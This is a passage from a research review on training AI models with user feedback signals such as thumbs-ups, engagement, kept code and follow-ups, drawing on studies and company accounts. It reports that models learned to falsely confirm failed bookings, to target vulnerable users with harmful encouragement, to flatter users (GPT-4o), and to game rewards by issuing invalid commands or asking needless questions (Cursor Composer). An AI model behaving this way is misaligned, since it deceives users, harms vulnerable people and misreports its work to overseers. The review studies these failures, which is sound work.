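A reward for keeping the conversation going should discourage goodbyes. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, tried such a reward on an app from Chai Research, where people talk with chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. They used a small reward model to choose which of the chatbot's four candidate replies the user saw, without retraining the chatbot itself.

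One experiment compared three reward models. One predicted whether the user would continue the conversation, one whether the user would accept the reply without asking for another, and one whether both would happen. Separate groups of new users talked to the chatbot with each reward model for thirty days, and another group talked to it without one.

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in share of users active on day 30 |
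|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The reward model that chose replies to prolong the conversation did prolong it, but raised retention the least. The one that chose replies users would accept barely affected length but raised retention twice as much (24.7 versus 12.1). The retention figures have margins of about 4.5 points, so that difference is probably real, while the difference between 24.7 and 30.3 may be chance.

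This fits the model from Kleinberg and colleagues, in which a session can grow longer without benefiting the user, but a user returns only if the visit seems worthwhile. It doesn't confirm the model, because the app didn't record how its users fared.

Conversation length also depended on things other than what the chatbot wrote. When Irvine and colleagues delayed each reply by one second, conversations became 3 percent shorter, and a two-second delay made them 6 percent shorter. Star ratings were not a very useful alternative because 84 percent of them were the maximum of four. A reward model that predicted four stars lengthened conversations by only about 1 percent. Reward models that predicted at least two or at least three stars lengthened them by 9 to 10 percent, so avoiding bad replies apparently mattered more than finding excellent ones.

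The chatbot was small even by the standards of 2023, and the paper is rough, with some figures still marked "X". A larger problem is that the researchers did not analyze the replies each reward model chose, so we don't know what the chatbot was writing when it brought more people back.

### When a few users reward harmful advice

Averages over all users can also hide what happens to a minority. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small Llama 3 model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, a kind of signal that OpenAI also used in the GPT-4o update it withdrew in April 2025. Other language models played the users and gave the feedback. In each round, the researchers collected feedback on the current version of the assistant, then trained it on the conversations with especially good or bad feedback.

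In one setting, a user asks the assistant to book a ticket, but the booking tool fails and the user can't see the error. Admitting the failure tended to bring bad feedback, so the assistant learned to report that the booking had succeeded, or to question whether the trip was a good idea. Here a language model learned the behavior that Lang and colleagues had derived in theory, in their example of a hidden installation error.

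In another setting, simulated users describe a temptation, such as returning to drug use. When every user rewarded encouragement to give in, the assistant learned to provide it. Williams and colleagues then made only some users susceptible to such encouragement. Background text implied that these users were gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot, and that the others made their own decisions. Even when only 2 percent of users were susceptible, the assistant learned to encourage them while giving everyone else proper advice.

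To see why training would find such a small group, suppose susceptible users give a thumbs-up to encouragement 90 percent of the time and to sound advice 30 percent of the time. Other users give one to encouragement 10 percent of the time and to sound advice 80 percent of the time.

| What the assistant does | Overall rate of thumbs-ups |
|---|---|
| Encourages everyone | 0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.1 = 11.6% |
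| Gives everyone sound advice | 0.02 × 0.3 + 0.98 × 0.8 = 79.0% |
| Encourages only susceptible users | 0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.8 = 80.2% |

The best-rated policy treats the groups differently, and a company tracking its average rating would see a small improvement. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity didn't help much either. Scores often stayed the same after training on feedback, and when 2 percent of users were susceptible, the scores matched the original model's.

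Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Adding ordinary safety data, even as three quarters of the training data, did little to reduce the harmful encouragement, although it improved the test scores. Using another language model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking task, the filter stopped the false confirmations, but the assistant learned to steer users away from booking instead, which the filter was worse at catching. Asking the trained model to write out its reasoning was not a safeguard either, because the reasoning nearly always justified the harmful reply as good for the user.

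The researchers wrote the instructions that made simulated users reward harm, so the experiment can't show how many real people would do so, or how clearly their messages would give them away. Williams and colleagues accept this but reply that a very small minority is enough to produce the behavior. They also got similar behavior from larger models, and without describing the susceptible users as gullible. If users differ in what they reward, and the conversation contains clues to the difference, training can teach a model to use those clues. Personalization relies on the same ability, and a thumbs-up looks the same whether the user wanted a shorter answer or permission to relapse.

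### Letting raters see what happens next

In the booking task, users would have given different feedback if they had known they had no ticket. Liang and colleagues tested a remedy for this by showing raters the consequences before they gave feedback. In their main task, a customer wants, say, a television with 8K resolution and can choose among three. The assistant has a full table of features, but the customer has to ask the assistant about them. After the conversation, the customer buys one television or none.

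Raters compared visits to two shops and chose the better service, and the researchers trained small Llama models on 10,000 of these comparisons. A larger Llama model played the customer, the rater and the simulator that supplied the outcome. For ordinary training, the rater judged the conversations without knowing whether the purchased television had 8K resolution. For hindsight training, the rater was told before judging.

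Liang and colleagues defined "true utility" as 0 if the customer buys nothing and −1 if the purchase lacks the required feature. Otherwise, it is the lowest price of a suitable set divided by the price paid. If suitable sets cost $1,438 and $1,860 and the customer buys the more expensive one, the utility is 1,438/1,860, or 0.77.

With simulated customers, one model trained on immediate ratings reached an average satisfaction of 0.97, on a scale from −1 to 1, but a true utility of −0.71. Customers rated its advice highly even though it mostly led them to buy the wrong thing. The hindsight-trained version had lower satisfaction, 0.41, but a higher true utility, 0.18.

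The researchers then had 200 real people each use one of two trained assistants. Participants rated the service before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement. Those who had bought something could then return it, and the researchers counted a return as regret.

| | Assistant trained on immediate ratings | Assistant trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
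| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret | 64% | 23% |

Immediate satisfaction ratings could not distinguish an assistant that left people worse off from one that left them better off. The ratings correlated with true utility among people who used the hindsight-trained assistant, but not detectably among those who used the other. So the same question, asked of similar people, measured true utility better for the hindsight-trained assistant.

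The study is limited because participants spent only about five minutes on it, received their requirement from the researchers, read responses generated in advance and risked no money of their own. But it is one of the few training experiments in which real people learned how the advice had turned out.

### Is a simulated future a valid measure?

Liang and colleagues argue persuasively that even an inaccurate simulation should help. The assistant's words shape a rater's guess about the outcome, so training can raise the rating by making that guess too optimistic. If the simulator has no access to the conversation, the assistant's claims can't change the simulated outcome, so training doesn't reward distorting them.

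This removes one source of bias, but a simulator can also be wrong for reasons unrelated to persuasion. In the shop experiment, the simulator only had to look up a feature in a table, so predicting the future amounted to checking a fact. No such table exists for most advice. A simulator that hadn't seen the tenant's lease might assume that thirty days' notice is normal and describe an uneventful move. A rater who read this would reward the wrong answer with more confidence than before. When the researchers used a smaller model as the simulator, utility fell from 0.18 to 0.12, which is encouraging, but they tested this only in the shop.

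The supporting theorem doesn't cover this problem because it assumes that the simulated days are accurate. It limits only how much a rater misses when the simulation stops after N steps. If each step counts for γ times as much as the one before, the part left out is at most γ^(N+1) of everything that could matter. With daily steps and γ = 0.99, a simulated month leaves out as much as 0.99^31, or 73 percent. A longer simulation reduces this share.

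Raters can also see an accurate outcome without knowing what would have happened otherwise. Liang and colleagues report a failure in which a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. The hindsight-trained assistant presented a $950 machine as the only suitable one, although a $770 machine also had adjustable racks. The customer got the right racks and had no reason to complain. Hindsight about the purchase measured whether it met the customer's requirement, but not whether it was the best choice.

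The researchers checked the simulated raters against people in ten scenarios, and the model chose the same shop as the majority of 30 participants every time. That is reassuring about these raters, though a true agreement rate of only 74 percent would still produce ten matches out of ten about one time in twenty. Nobody checked the simulated outcomes against what later happened to real users. A company would need that evidence before using simulated outcomes for advice about leases, jobs or health.

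### Accepted suggestions and kept code

With some work, users soon reveal what they think of it by using it. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, trains on this behavior. Its Tab model suggests the next edit as a programmer types, and the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the reward with a simplified example: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If p is the chance of acceptance, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

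0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model does best by making a suggestion only when p is above 25 percent. After training, it made 21 percent fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28 percent higher rate. Multiplying 0.79 by 1.28 gives 1.01, so for the same amount of work users accepted about as many suggestions as before and had fewer bad ones to ignore. That is a real improvement, at least if programmers accept suggestions for good reasons.

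In March 2026 Cursor described a similar method for Composer, a model that carries out larger programming tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the company turns users' responses into rewards and can release a new version every five hours. In an A/B test, the model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28 percent more often, and users sent 3.13 percent fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. The new version was also 10.3 percent faster. Some of the drop in complaints may be due to speed, since delays alone shortened conversations on Chai's app.

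Composer also learned two ways to avoid a bad reward. Cursor originally discarded examples in which the model issued an invalid command to one of its tools, so the model learned to do this on tasks it was likely to fail. Later it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written.

Expected reward explains both habits. Suppose a kept edit earns 1, a rejected one earns −1, and a hard task has a 30 percent chance of success. Attempting the task has an expected reward of −0.4, while avoiding it earns 0. Tab's reward works the same way, and there it usefully taught the model to hold back, because it is often right to suggest nothing when a suggestion would be a guess. However, a programmer who has asked Composer for a repair needs an attempt or a good reason for not making one. The tenant would have been better off with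 a clarifying question, but a model can learn to ask questions whether or not it needs the answers.

Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with when real users judge the work. They write that if the reward captures what users want, raising it leads by definition to a better model. That is true, but whether the reward captures what users want is the question of construct validity. Cursor found Composer's needless questions by monitoring how often the model edited code. It couldn't have found them from the reward, because asking them kept the reward from falling.

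Replacing users with automatic tests doesn't solve this. Cursor trained a later model, Composer 2.5, partly by deleting features from working programs and rewarding the model when the features it rebuilt passed the tests. The company reports that creating many such tasks can also cause unexpected reward hacking.

### Follow-up messages

Whether a user keeps an edit is a yes-or-no measure, whereas a follow-up message can explain what was wrong. The message can also arrive well after the response. If the tenant reopened the conversation a week later and wrote "my lease says sixty days", her message would contain information that her thumbs-up could not.

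Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, use such messages without turning them into ratings. They show the model the user's next message and calculate how likely it would now be to write each word of its original reply. Suppose a user asks for a yes or no, gets "YES, water is wet" and complains about the extra words. If the complaint lowers the probability of "water" from 0.6 to 0.1, the training signal for that word is log(0.1/0.6), or −1.8. Training makes words with negative values less likely and those with positive values more likely.

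One experiment trained four small models on 14,000 real conversations, selected because users had given some kind of feedback in them. An 8-billion-parameter model improved from 49.3 to 51.9 percent on AlpacaEval, where an automatic judge compares answers, and from 83.9 to 85.0 percent on a test of following instructions. A smaller model gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval but lost 1.2 on hard mathematics and coding prompts. With unselected conversations, the larger model's gain on AlpacaEval shrank to 1.4 points. Ordinary follow-up messages therefore contain useful information, but the benchmark gains were modest, and the users who wrote the messages never tried the new models.

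The same method adapted quickly to individual preferences, such as a preference for short, casual answers. In tests where a language model played the user and judged the answers, the adapted model beat the original more than 85 percent of the time after 50 interactions. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that the method can't by itself distinguish good feedback from bad, so a user could steer a model towards misleading or unsafe replies.

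A message can also contain several requests that shouldn't all affect future users. In *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2026) sort the parts of a message by whether an answer could have fully met the original request without them. A factual correction changes the model's default behavior, because every good answer has to get the fact right. A good answer could do without a kitchen analogy, so a request for one goes to a second component of the system, which learns when such refinements are appropriate. An unrelated request for a poem produces no update.

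A thumbs-down combines errors in a reply with the user's taste, and this method separates them. But the model does the sorting, so it can misread a complaint, and the method still depends on the user noticing the mistake.

### One edit, several lessons

Users of writing assistants often correct drafts themselves, and their edits look like unusually good evidence because people make them for their own purposes. In *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026) point out that training can use an edit in three ways: as a text to imitate, as evidence that the edited version is better than the draft, or as a penalty that grows with the amount of editing.

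They tested imitation and comparison with simulated users who wanted emails or summaries in a particular style. "Strong" users corrected every departure from that style, while "weak" users corrected only some. The researchers then measured how much a strong user would still have to edit, relative to the length of the draft. These are the results for summaries:

| Training method | After edits by strong users | After edits by weak users |
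|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Imitate the edited text | 0.54 | 0.93 |
| Prefer the edited text to the draft | 1.08 | 0.83 |
| Both together | 0.21 | 0.36 |

Imitation worked fairly well when users had corrected everything, but it barely helped when they had stopped halfway, because the model was copying unfinished work. Comparison was more useful with the partial edits, since a half-corrected draft is still better than the original. With the complete edits, comparison produced drafts that needed more correction than those produced with no training. Combining the methods worked best for summaries, but comparison alone did as well or better for emails.

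How well an edit works as a measure depends on what the training method assumes about the person who made it, and real users probably vary between strong and weak from day to day. Misra and colleagues leave a test with real people to future work.

### What each signal taught

| Signal | What changed | Source of the training signal | Evidence for the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts | More cheerful tone, fewer questions, needless goodbyes | Real users | Real users |
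| Continued conversations or accepted replies | Longer conversations or more return visits, through the choice of replies | Real users | Real users |
| Thumbs-ups | False booking confirmations, harmful encouragement of susceptible users | Simulated users | Simulated users and automatic judges |
| Immediate ratings of shopping advice | False claims about products | Simulated users | Simulated users and 200 real participants |
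| Ratings after a simulated outcome | More truthful claims, some omissions | Simulated users | Simulated users and 200 real participants |
| Accepted code suggestions | Fewer suggestions, more of them accepted | Real users | Real users |
| Kept code and dissatisfied follow-ups | More edits kept, but also broken commands and needless questions until Cursor changed the reward | Real users | Real users and company monitoring |
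| Content of follow-up messages | Somewhat better instruction following, adaptation to personal style | Real users for the first, simulated for the second | Benchmarks for the first, simulated users for the second |
| Edits to drafts | Closer match to preferred style, depending on the training method | Simulated users | Simulated users |

The rows aren't a ranking, because the studies used different models, tasks and training methods. No one appears to have trained the same assistant on each of these signals and followed its users afterwards. The most reliable comparisons are within studies, such as between different weights on hearts or between ratings given before and after the outcome.

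The unwanted habits arose in similar ways in the experiments with real and simulated users. Users tend to give hearts at the end of conversations, simulated customers couldn't see the failed booking, and Cursor's reward ignored code that Composer didn't write. In each case, the model learned behavior that scored well because of when the signal was recorded or what it missed.

The experiments differ in how serious the harm was. Models trained on signals from real users learned to say goodbye and ask evasive questions, while only models trained with simulated users encouraged people to take drugs. That may be because the simulated users were built to reward it. But Meta and Cursor reported averages across their users, which could hide similar harm, since an average in the simulations did not reveal harm to 2 percent of people.

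## Company records: ratings and usage figures in deployed assistants

On Friday, April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users who tried it before the release had liked it, but by Monday OpenAI was withdrawing it because it flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is the fullest account any company has given of training on users' ratings in a way it later regretted.

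### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI trains ChatGPT with several reward signals, which cover whether a response is correct, helpful, safe, in line with the company's published guidelines and liked by users. The April update added another signal, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The update also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and brought in fresher data, among other things. Each change had looked beneficial on its own.

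OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Invented numbers show how harmless-looking changes could do this. If the primary signal subtracts 1 point from a flattering reply and each of three changes adds 0.4, flattery lowers the reply's score by 0.6 points with one change and by 0.2 with two. With all three, it raises the score by 0.2, and training begins to encourage it. OpenAI has not published the real weights.

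OpenAI then reviewed the combined model. It generally did well on offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test prompts on subjects such as mathematics, coding and chat, but none of those required for a launch tracked sycophancy. In an A/B test, the small group of users who got the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behavior "felt" slightly off. The company weighed the testers' unease against the users' approval and launched the update.

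Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former employees for the New York Times report *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. They report that engineers built many candidate versions and A/B tested a handful. Four employees said that users preferred the responses of one version, which staff called HH, and were more likely to come back the next day. But the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to prolong conversations and to praise the user.

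The two accounts differ on what the testers noticed. OpenAI says its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy and some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told the reporters that the tone team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy before the launch. Perhaps both are describing the same complaint, but if the employees are right, the testers had identified the problem as sycophancy.

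After the release, users complained about the flattery. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

### What the account establishes

The A/B test was a poor check on the new reward because it relied on much the same evidence. OpenAI judges such tests by thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. A model trained partly to win thumbs-ups should score well on them whether or not it has become more helpful. Campbell and Fiske advised comparing measures that use different methods. The only different method here was the expert testers' judgment, which conflicted with the other results.

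That doesn't prove that expert testers are generally the better guide, because OpenAI has not reported how often the testers had misgivings about updates that turned out fine.

The account also does not establish that the thumbs signal caused the sycophancy. That would have required an ablation, in which engineers retrain the model without one component and compare the results, and OpenAI published none. OpenAI wrote that each of the changes "may have played a part" and that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses". Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that teams inside the company reached a firmer conclusion, that training had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. This conclusion is better informed than an outsider's guess, but no measurements accompany it.

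The version that OpenAI restored dated from late March, before the April update, and it was sycophantic too, which suggests that the new signal wasn't the whole cause. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said at the time that the last couple of updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic.

This doesn't rule out user feedback as a cause, because GPT-4o had learned from another form of it. *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025), a Wall Street Journal report, describes a method that staff called "local user preference optimization". It trained the model on users' choices between pairs of responses, which ChatGPT was showing millions of times a day. Early versions of GPT-4o trained heavily this way improved little on internal tests of science and reasoning, but did far better than OpenAI expected on LM Arena, the public comparison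 site. Users may have been responding to real qualities that the internal tests missed, such as clarity, but the gap between the two results was a reason to find out what those qualities were.

Simulations by Williams and colleagues showed that an A/B test can also miss harm to a small group. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07 percent of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which would be about 70 people in a test with 100,000 users. Even if the new version had harmed all 70 and they had all disliked it, the average would barely have changed, and they may well have liked it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, though we can't tell from such cases how many of the crises would have happened anyway.

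### Should thumbs remain a reward?

Critics pointed out that OpenAI had promised better tests but not an end to training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. They wanted the company to use one-click feedback only to assess models, never as a reward. Schechner and colleagues report that some OpenAI staff had warned earlier that overusing such signals could make a model unsafe.

OpenAI argues that the signal is worth keeping because it is often useful. A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, and real use reveals problems that internal tests miss. The company blamed its interpretation of the feedback rather than the feedback itself.

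This argument is stronger for the thumbs-down than for the thumbs-up. When a user complains about a response, someone can examine it and may find an error. But users approve of flattering answers as well as correct ones. A company could use complaints to find faults without rewarding the assistant for approval.

The critics' proposal would reduce the pressure on the measure but not remove it, because choosing the best-scoring of several finished models also optimizes for the score. If five versions differ only by chance in how agreeable they are, the most agreeable will on average be 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. That is a mild effect compared with reinforcement learning, but HH won this kind of comparison after training had already favored what users liked.

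OpenAI kept using user feedback. In August 2025 it wrote that it had "changed how we use feedback", but did not say how. GPT-5, released the same month, includes a router that chooses between a quick model and a slower reasoning model. OpenAI trains the router on when users switch models, which responses they prefer and how often the answers are correct. In a December memo, Altman told staff that the top priority was to improve the models through "better use of user signals", and gave a high rank on LM Arena as an example of the goal. The company told Schechner and colleagues that it had adjusted training so that user feedback could not become too powerful. It also said that it balances this feedback with expert review, but it has given no figures for the balance.

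### Ratings of potentially disempowering conversations

The April episode concerns one model, while Anthropic's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings cover more than a year of conversations with Claude. In *Who's in Charge?* (January 2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues used these ratings to study how people rate conversations that might harm them.

The researchers looked for three kinds of "disempowerment potential". A conversation might leave the user with false beliefs, replace the user's value judgments with the assistant's, or lead the user to act against their values. Claude Haiku 4.5 first screened out clearly irrelevant conversations, such as pure coding. Claude Opus 4.5 then graded the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe for each kind. For false beliefs, an assistant that lets a wrong statistic pass is graded mild, and one that confirms a delusion is graded severe.

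More than 95 percent of the model's grades were within one level of a human's. That standard is lenient on a four-level scale, since a classifier that labeled everything "mild" would be off by more than one level only on severe cases. Severe belief distortion appeared in about 1 in 1,300 of 1.5 million ordinary conversations from December 2025.

Sharma and colleagues graded 563,612 conversations that users had rated between October 2024 and November 2025. Users gave 79.8 percent of them a thumbs-up. On each of the three dimensions, that share was higher among conversations with moderate or severe potential, and the pattern held across topics.

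Part of this difference could come from timing. The average share of positive ratings across all conversations rose from 77.3 percent before May 2025 to 82.7 percent from then on, and flagged conversations also became more common. If three quarters of the flagged conversations came from the later months, their ratings would average 81.3 percent positive even if users were indifferent to disempowerment. Comparing conversations within each month would remove this effect.

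The pattern changed when the text suggested that users had acted on what the assistant told them or accepted it. The share of thumbs-ups fell well below the baseline when users had acted against their own values or adopted judgments that weren't their own. For example, some had sent a partner a message that Claude drafted and then regretted it. The share stayed above the baseline when users had come to hold false beliefs.

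The data can't show that people rate advice accurately once they have tried it, because the classifier recognized regretted actions largely by expressions of regret, such as "I should have listened to my own intuition". People who say that will seldom click the thumbs-up, and someone who took the same action and was pleased with the result would not have appeared in this group. The result for false beliefs is more informative, because most of those users still believed what the assistant had confirmed. They would probably have given another thumbs-up a week later. A delayed rating is better than an immediate one only if the user has found out in the meantime whether the assistant was right.

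Sharma and colleagues state two main limits. The ratings apply to whole conversations, so a rating can't be traced to the turn that caused concern, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different response. A person whom Claude told "you're absolutely right" might have been just as happy with a kind reply that raised a doubt. The data do show that users didn't generally mark these conversations down, which they would have done if they had noticed the problem and disliked it.

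A rise in approval also may not carry over into training. The researchers wrote 360 artificial prompts that invited disempowering replies and generated 32 responses to each. They then used one of Anthropic's reward models, trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless responses, to select the best. Selecting from more candidates didn't make disempowering replies much more or less common. The reward model evidently didn't reproduce the preference suggested by the raw thumbs ratings, but it didn't guard against disempowering replies either.

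"Disempowerment" is also a construct, and its measure has problems too. In one test prompt, an overwhelmed user who hasn't eaten by early afternoon asks the assistant to "just decide for me". One reply tells the user to stop and eat, then work for 45 minutes. Another gives nearly the same advice but adds that the user knows best and asks what sounds doable. The grader counted the first reply as disempowering, but the reward model strongly preferred it. Many people would prefer it too. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the grader sometimes classified identical advice differently because of such added phrases, and that users' approval might reflect a robust human desire to defer.

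### Who chooses to rate

All of these figures come from users who chose to give feedback. Anthropic warns that these people may not represent its users as a whole, and that they probably rate conversations they found especially good or bad. Such feedback can also be very rare, as hearts were on Meta's chatbot.

When few users leave ratings, the share that are positive can rise without anyone becoming more satisfied. Suppose an assistant satisfies 9,000 of its 10,000 users. One in 100 satisfied users clicks the thumbs-up, and one in 20 dissatisfied users clicks the thumbs-down. That makes 90 thumbs-ups and 50 thumbs-downs, or 64 percent positive. A warmer version satisfies the same 9,000 users but prompts twice as many of them to click, which makes 180 thumbs-ups and 50 thumbs-downs, or 78 percent positive. Randomly assigning users to the two versions would not fix this, because the version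 changes who clicks.

The same difficulty affects trends. The share of Claude's ratings that were thumbs-ups rose from 72.8 percent in December 2024 to 83.7 percent in October 2025. Better models are one explanation, but the mix of rated conversations also changed. As models make fewer basic mistakes, people have fewer to report, and the share of rated conversations about software fell over the period. Sharma and colleagues therefore can't say whether disempowering conversations became more common or only made up more of the feedback.

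Complaints come from a self-selected group as well. In April 2025 the users in the A/B test liked HH, while the people who posted about it in public hated it. Neither group was a random sample of ChatGPT's users, and OpenAI has not published a survey of such a sample. The public reaction was different that August, when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with the less effusive GPT-5 and so many users objected that Altman brought the old model back for subscribers. One user wrote that the strong bonds people had formed with it should count as "a measure of success".

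When OpenAI prepared to retire GPT-4o in February 2026, users protested again. The company said 0.1 percent of users still chose it every day, which Fortune (2026) put at about 100,000 people. Their attachment was real, but it is weak evidence of what the other 99.9 percent wanted or of whether the attachment was good for those who felt it.

### What developers say they count

In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), OpenAI said it judged success less by time spent or clicks than by whether users leave "having done what you came for". It added that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked, and it began suggesting breaks during long sessions. It also said it tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because returning shows that ChatGPT is useful. When OpenAI announced advertising in January 2026, it repeated that it does not optimize for time spent.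 Reece (2026) replied on his blog that a company making money from ads will find it hard not to optimize for more of them.

Press reports describe OpenAI's internal targets for user numbers. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users, according to four employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. A memo linked to the message set a goal of increasing daily users by 5 percent by the end of the year. *OpenAI's ChatGPT about to reach 1B weekly users* (Hess, 2026) reports that the company had also aimed for a billion weekly users by the end of 2025. It passed a billion only in the summer of 2026, and *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (The Express Tribune, 2026) attributes the delay to growing competition.

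These targets don't contradict the August statement. The number of daily users can rise while sessions get shorter, and OpenAI had said publicly that it counts return visits. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, return visits are also better evidence of benefit than session length.

If the four employees are right, return visits, which OpenAI still defends as evidence of usefulness, also favored HH, as the thumbs ratings did, yet the company withdrew the model within days. A longer test might have reversed the result once people grew tired of the flattery, as with Bing's worse search results. But a company trying to gain 5 percent more daily users in under three months has little time to run one.

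Frequent use can also mean different things. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) describes people using ChatGPT more often and for a broader range of tasks as deeper adoption. Most of them have probably found more uses for it. Yet Sharma and colleagues describe severely dependent users who compulsively consult an assistant about medicine, work, parenting and when to take a shower, and who would look like the deepest adopters in the usage data.

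Even the number of users is uncertain. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* notes that OpenAI acknowledges in its research that there are duplicates from people with several accounts, devices or browser cookies. Someone who uses ChatGPT on a phone and a laptop without logging in may count as two users. That would inflate the total and make each counted user seem to return less often than the real person does.

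Whether users did what they came to do would be a better measure than any of these, but OpenAI did not explain how it determines this. Usage logs alone are not enough, because a tenant who was given the wrong notice period and later comes back also counts as a returning user.

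## Tests of task completion against independent results

Rewarding an assistant for completing users' tasks, which sounds more objective than rewarding it for replies they like, still depends on a person or program to decide whether each task is complete. The person may be unable to tell, the program may check only part of the work, and even correct work may not bring the user the result they wanted it for. Researchers have looked for these faults in software, education and medicine by comparing task completion with a separate result.

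### Programmers who felt faster

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, followed 16 programmers through 246 tasks on open-source projects they had worked on for five years on average. The programmers listed real tasks they wanted to do, and the researchers, from the AI-testing organization METR, decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. The tools dated from the first half of 2025, mainly the Cursor editor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

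Tasks took 19 percent longer when the programmers could use AI. Before starting, they expected AI to cut the time per task by 24 percent, and afterwards they thought it had cut the time by 20 percent.

The programmers also supplied the measured times by recording how long they spent on each task. These logs disagreed with their overall impressions, and the logs are easier to trust. To estimate how much time AI had saved, a programmer had to compare the hours she spent with the hours the same task would have taken without it, which she never observed. Similarly, a user who clicks the thumbs-up on finished work can see that it is finished but not whether she would have finished sooner alone.

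Becker and colleagues defined the tasks before assigning them because other measures of output are easy to inflate. Earlier field studies found gains of 14 to 51 percent in lines of code or in the number of code changes saved or proposed. AI can raise all of these measures by writing longer code for the same function or by splitting one job into several.

The result comes from 16 experts working on code they knew well, and its 95 percent confidence interval runs from 2 to 39 percent. Becker and colleagues don't conclude that AI was useless elsewhere. Some programmers may also accept slower work if it is less tiring.

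The first study's result doesn't describe current tools. METR (2026) reported on a second experiment, begun in August 2025, with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. With AI, programmers from the first study took 18 percent less time per task, and new recruits took 4 percent less. Both confidence intervals include zero, but METR thinks the true gain is probably larger, because programmers had begun to avoid working without AI. Between 30 and 50 percent of them said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without it.

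Suppose a programmer has ten tasks. Eight take two hours each with or without AI, and the other two take 20 hours each by hand but two hours each with AI, so AI cuts her total from 56 hours to 20. If she withholds the two long tasks because she dreads having to do them by hand, the experiment finds no effect. METR's measure captured less of the tools' effect as they improved. Time per task also became harder to define, since some programmers did other work while an AI agent, a model that carries out many steps on its own, worked on the task.

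Surveys are easier to run than trials, but the first trial showed that self-reports should be treated with caution. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median reported increase in the value of their work was between 1.4 and 2 times. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of value of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier gap between perceived and measured speed.

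### Code that passes its tests

An automatic test doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the work. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, contains 500 real problems from open-source projects. For each problem, a model proposes a change to the code, which counts as a success if it passes a set of tests. Passing the tests would not be enough for a project to accept the change, because the project's maintainers also review it.

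METR (2026) compared test results with maintainers' judgments. Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 changes written by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. The tests had passed 265 of these changes, and METR estimates that the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of those 265, even after allowing for the maintainers' own inconsistency.

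METR needed this allowance because the maintainers also reviewed 47 changes by human programmers that the projects had accepted years before, and approved only 68 percent. METR therefore divided each model's approval rate by 0.68, so that a model with 34 percent approval scores 50 percent. The adjusted approval rates were on average 24 percentage points lower than the success rates measured by the tests.

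Dividing by 0.68 is correct if maintainers sometimes reject good changes but never approve bad ones. Suppose they also approve 20 percent of bad changes. If g is the share of the model's changes that are good, its approval rate is then 0.68g + 0.20(1 − g), and a rate of 34 percent implies that g is 29 percent, not the 50 percent obtained by dividing by 0.68. The adjustment can therefore overstate the models' performance. However, the study also put the models at a disadvantage, because they had one attempt and no chance to respond to criticism, whereas the human changes had already been through review and a maintainer might have recognized some of them.

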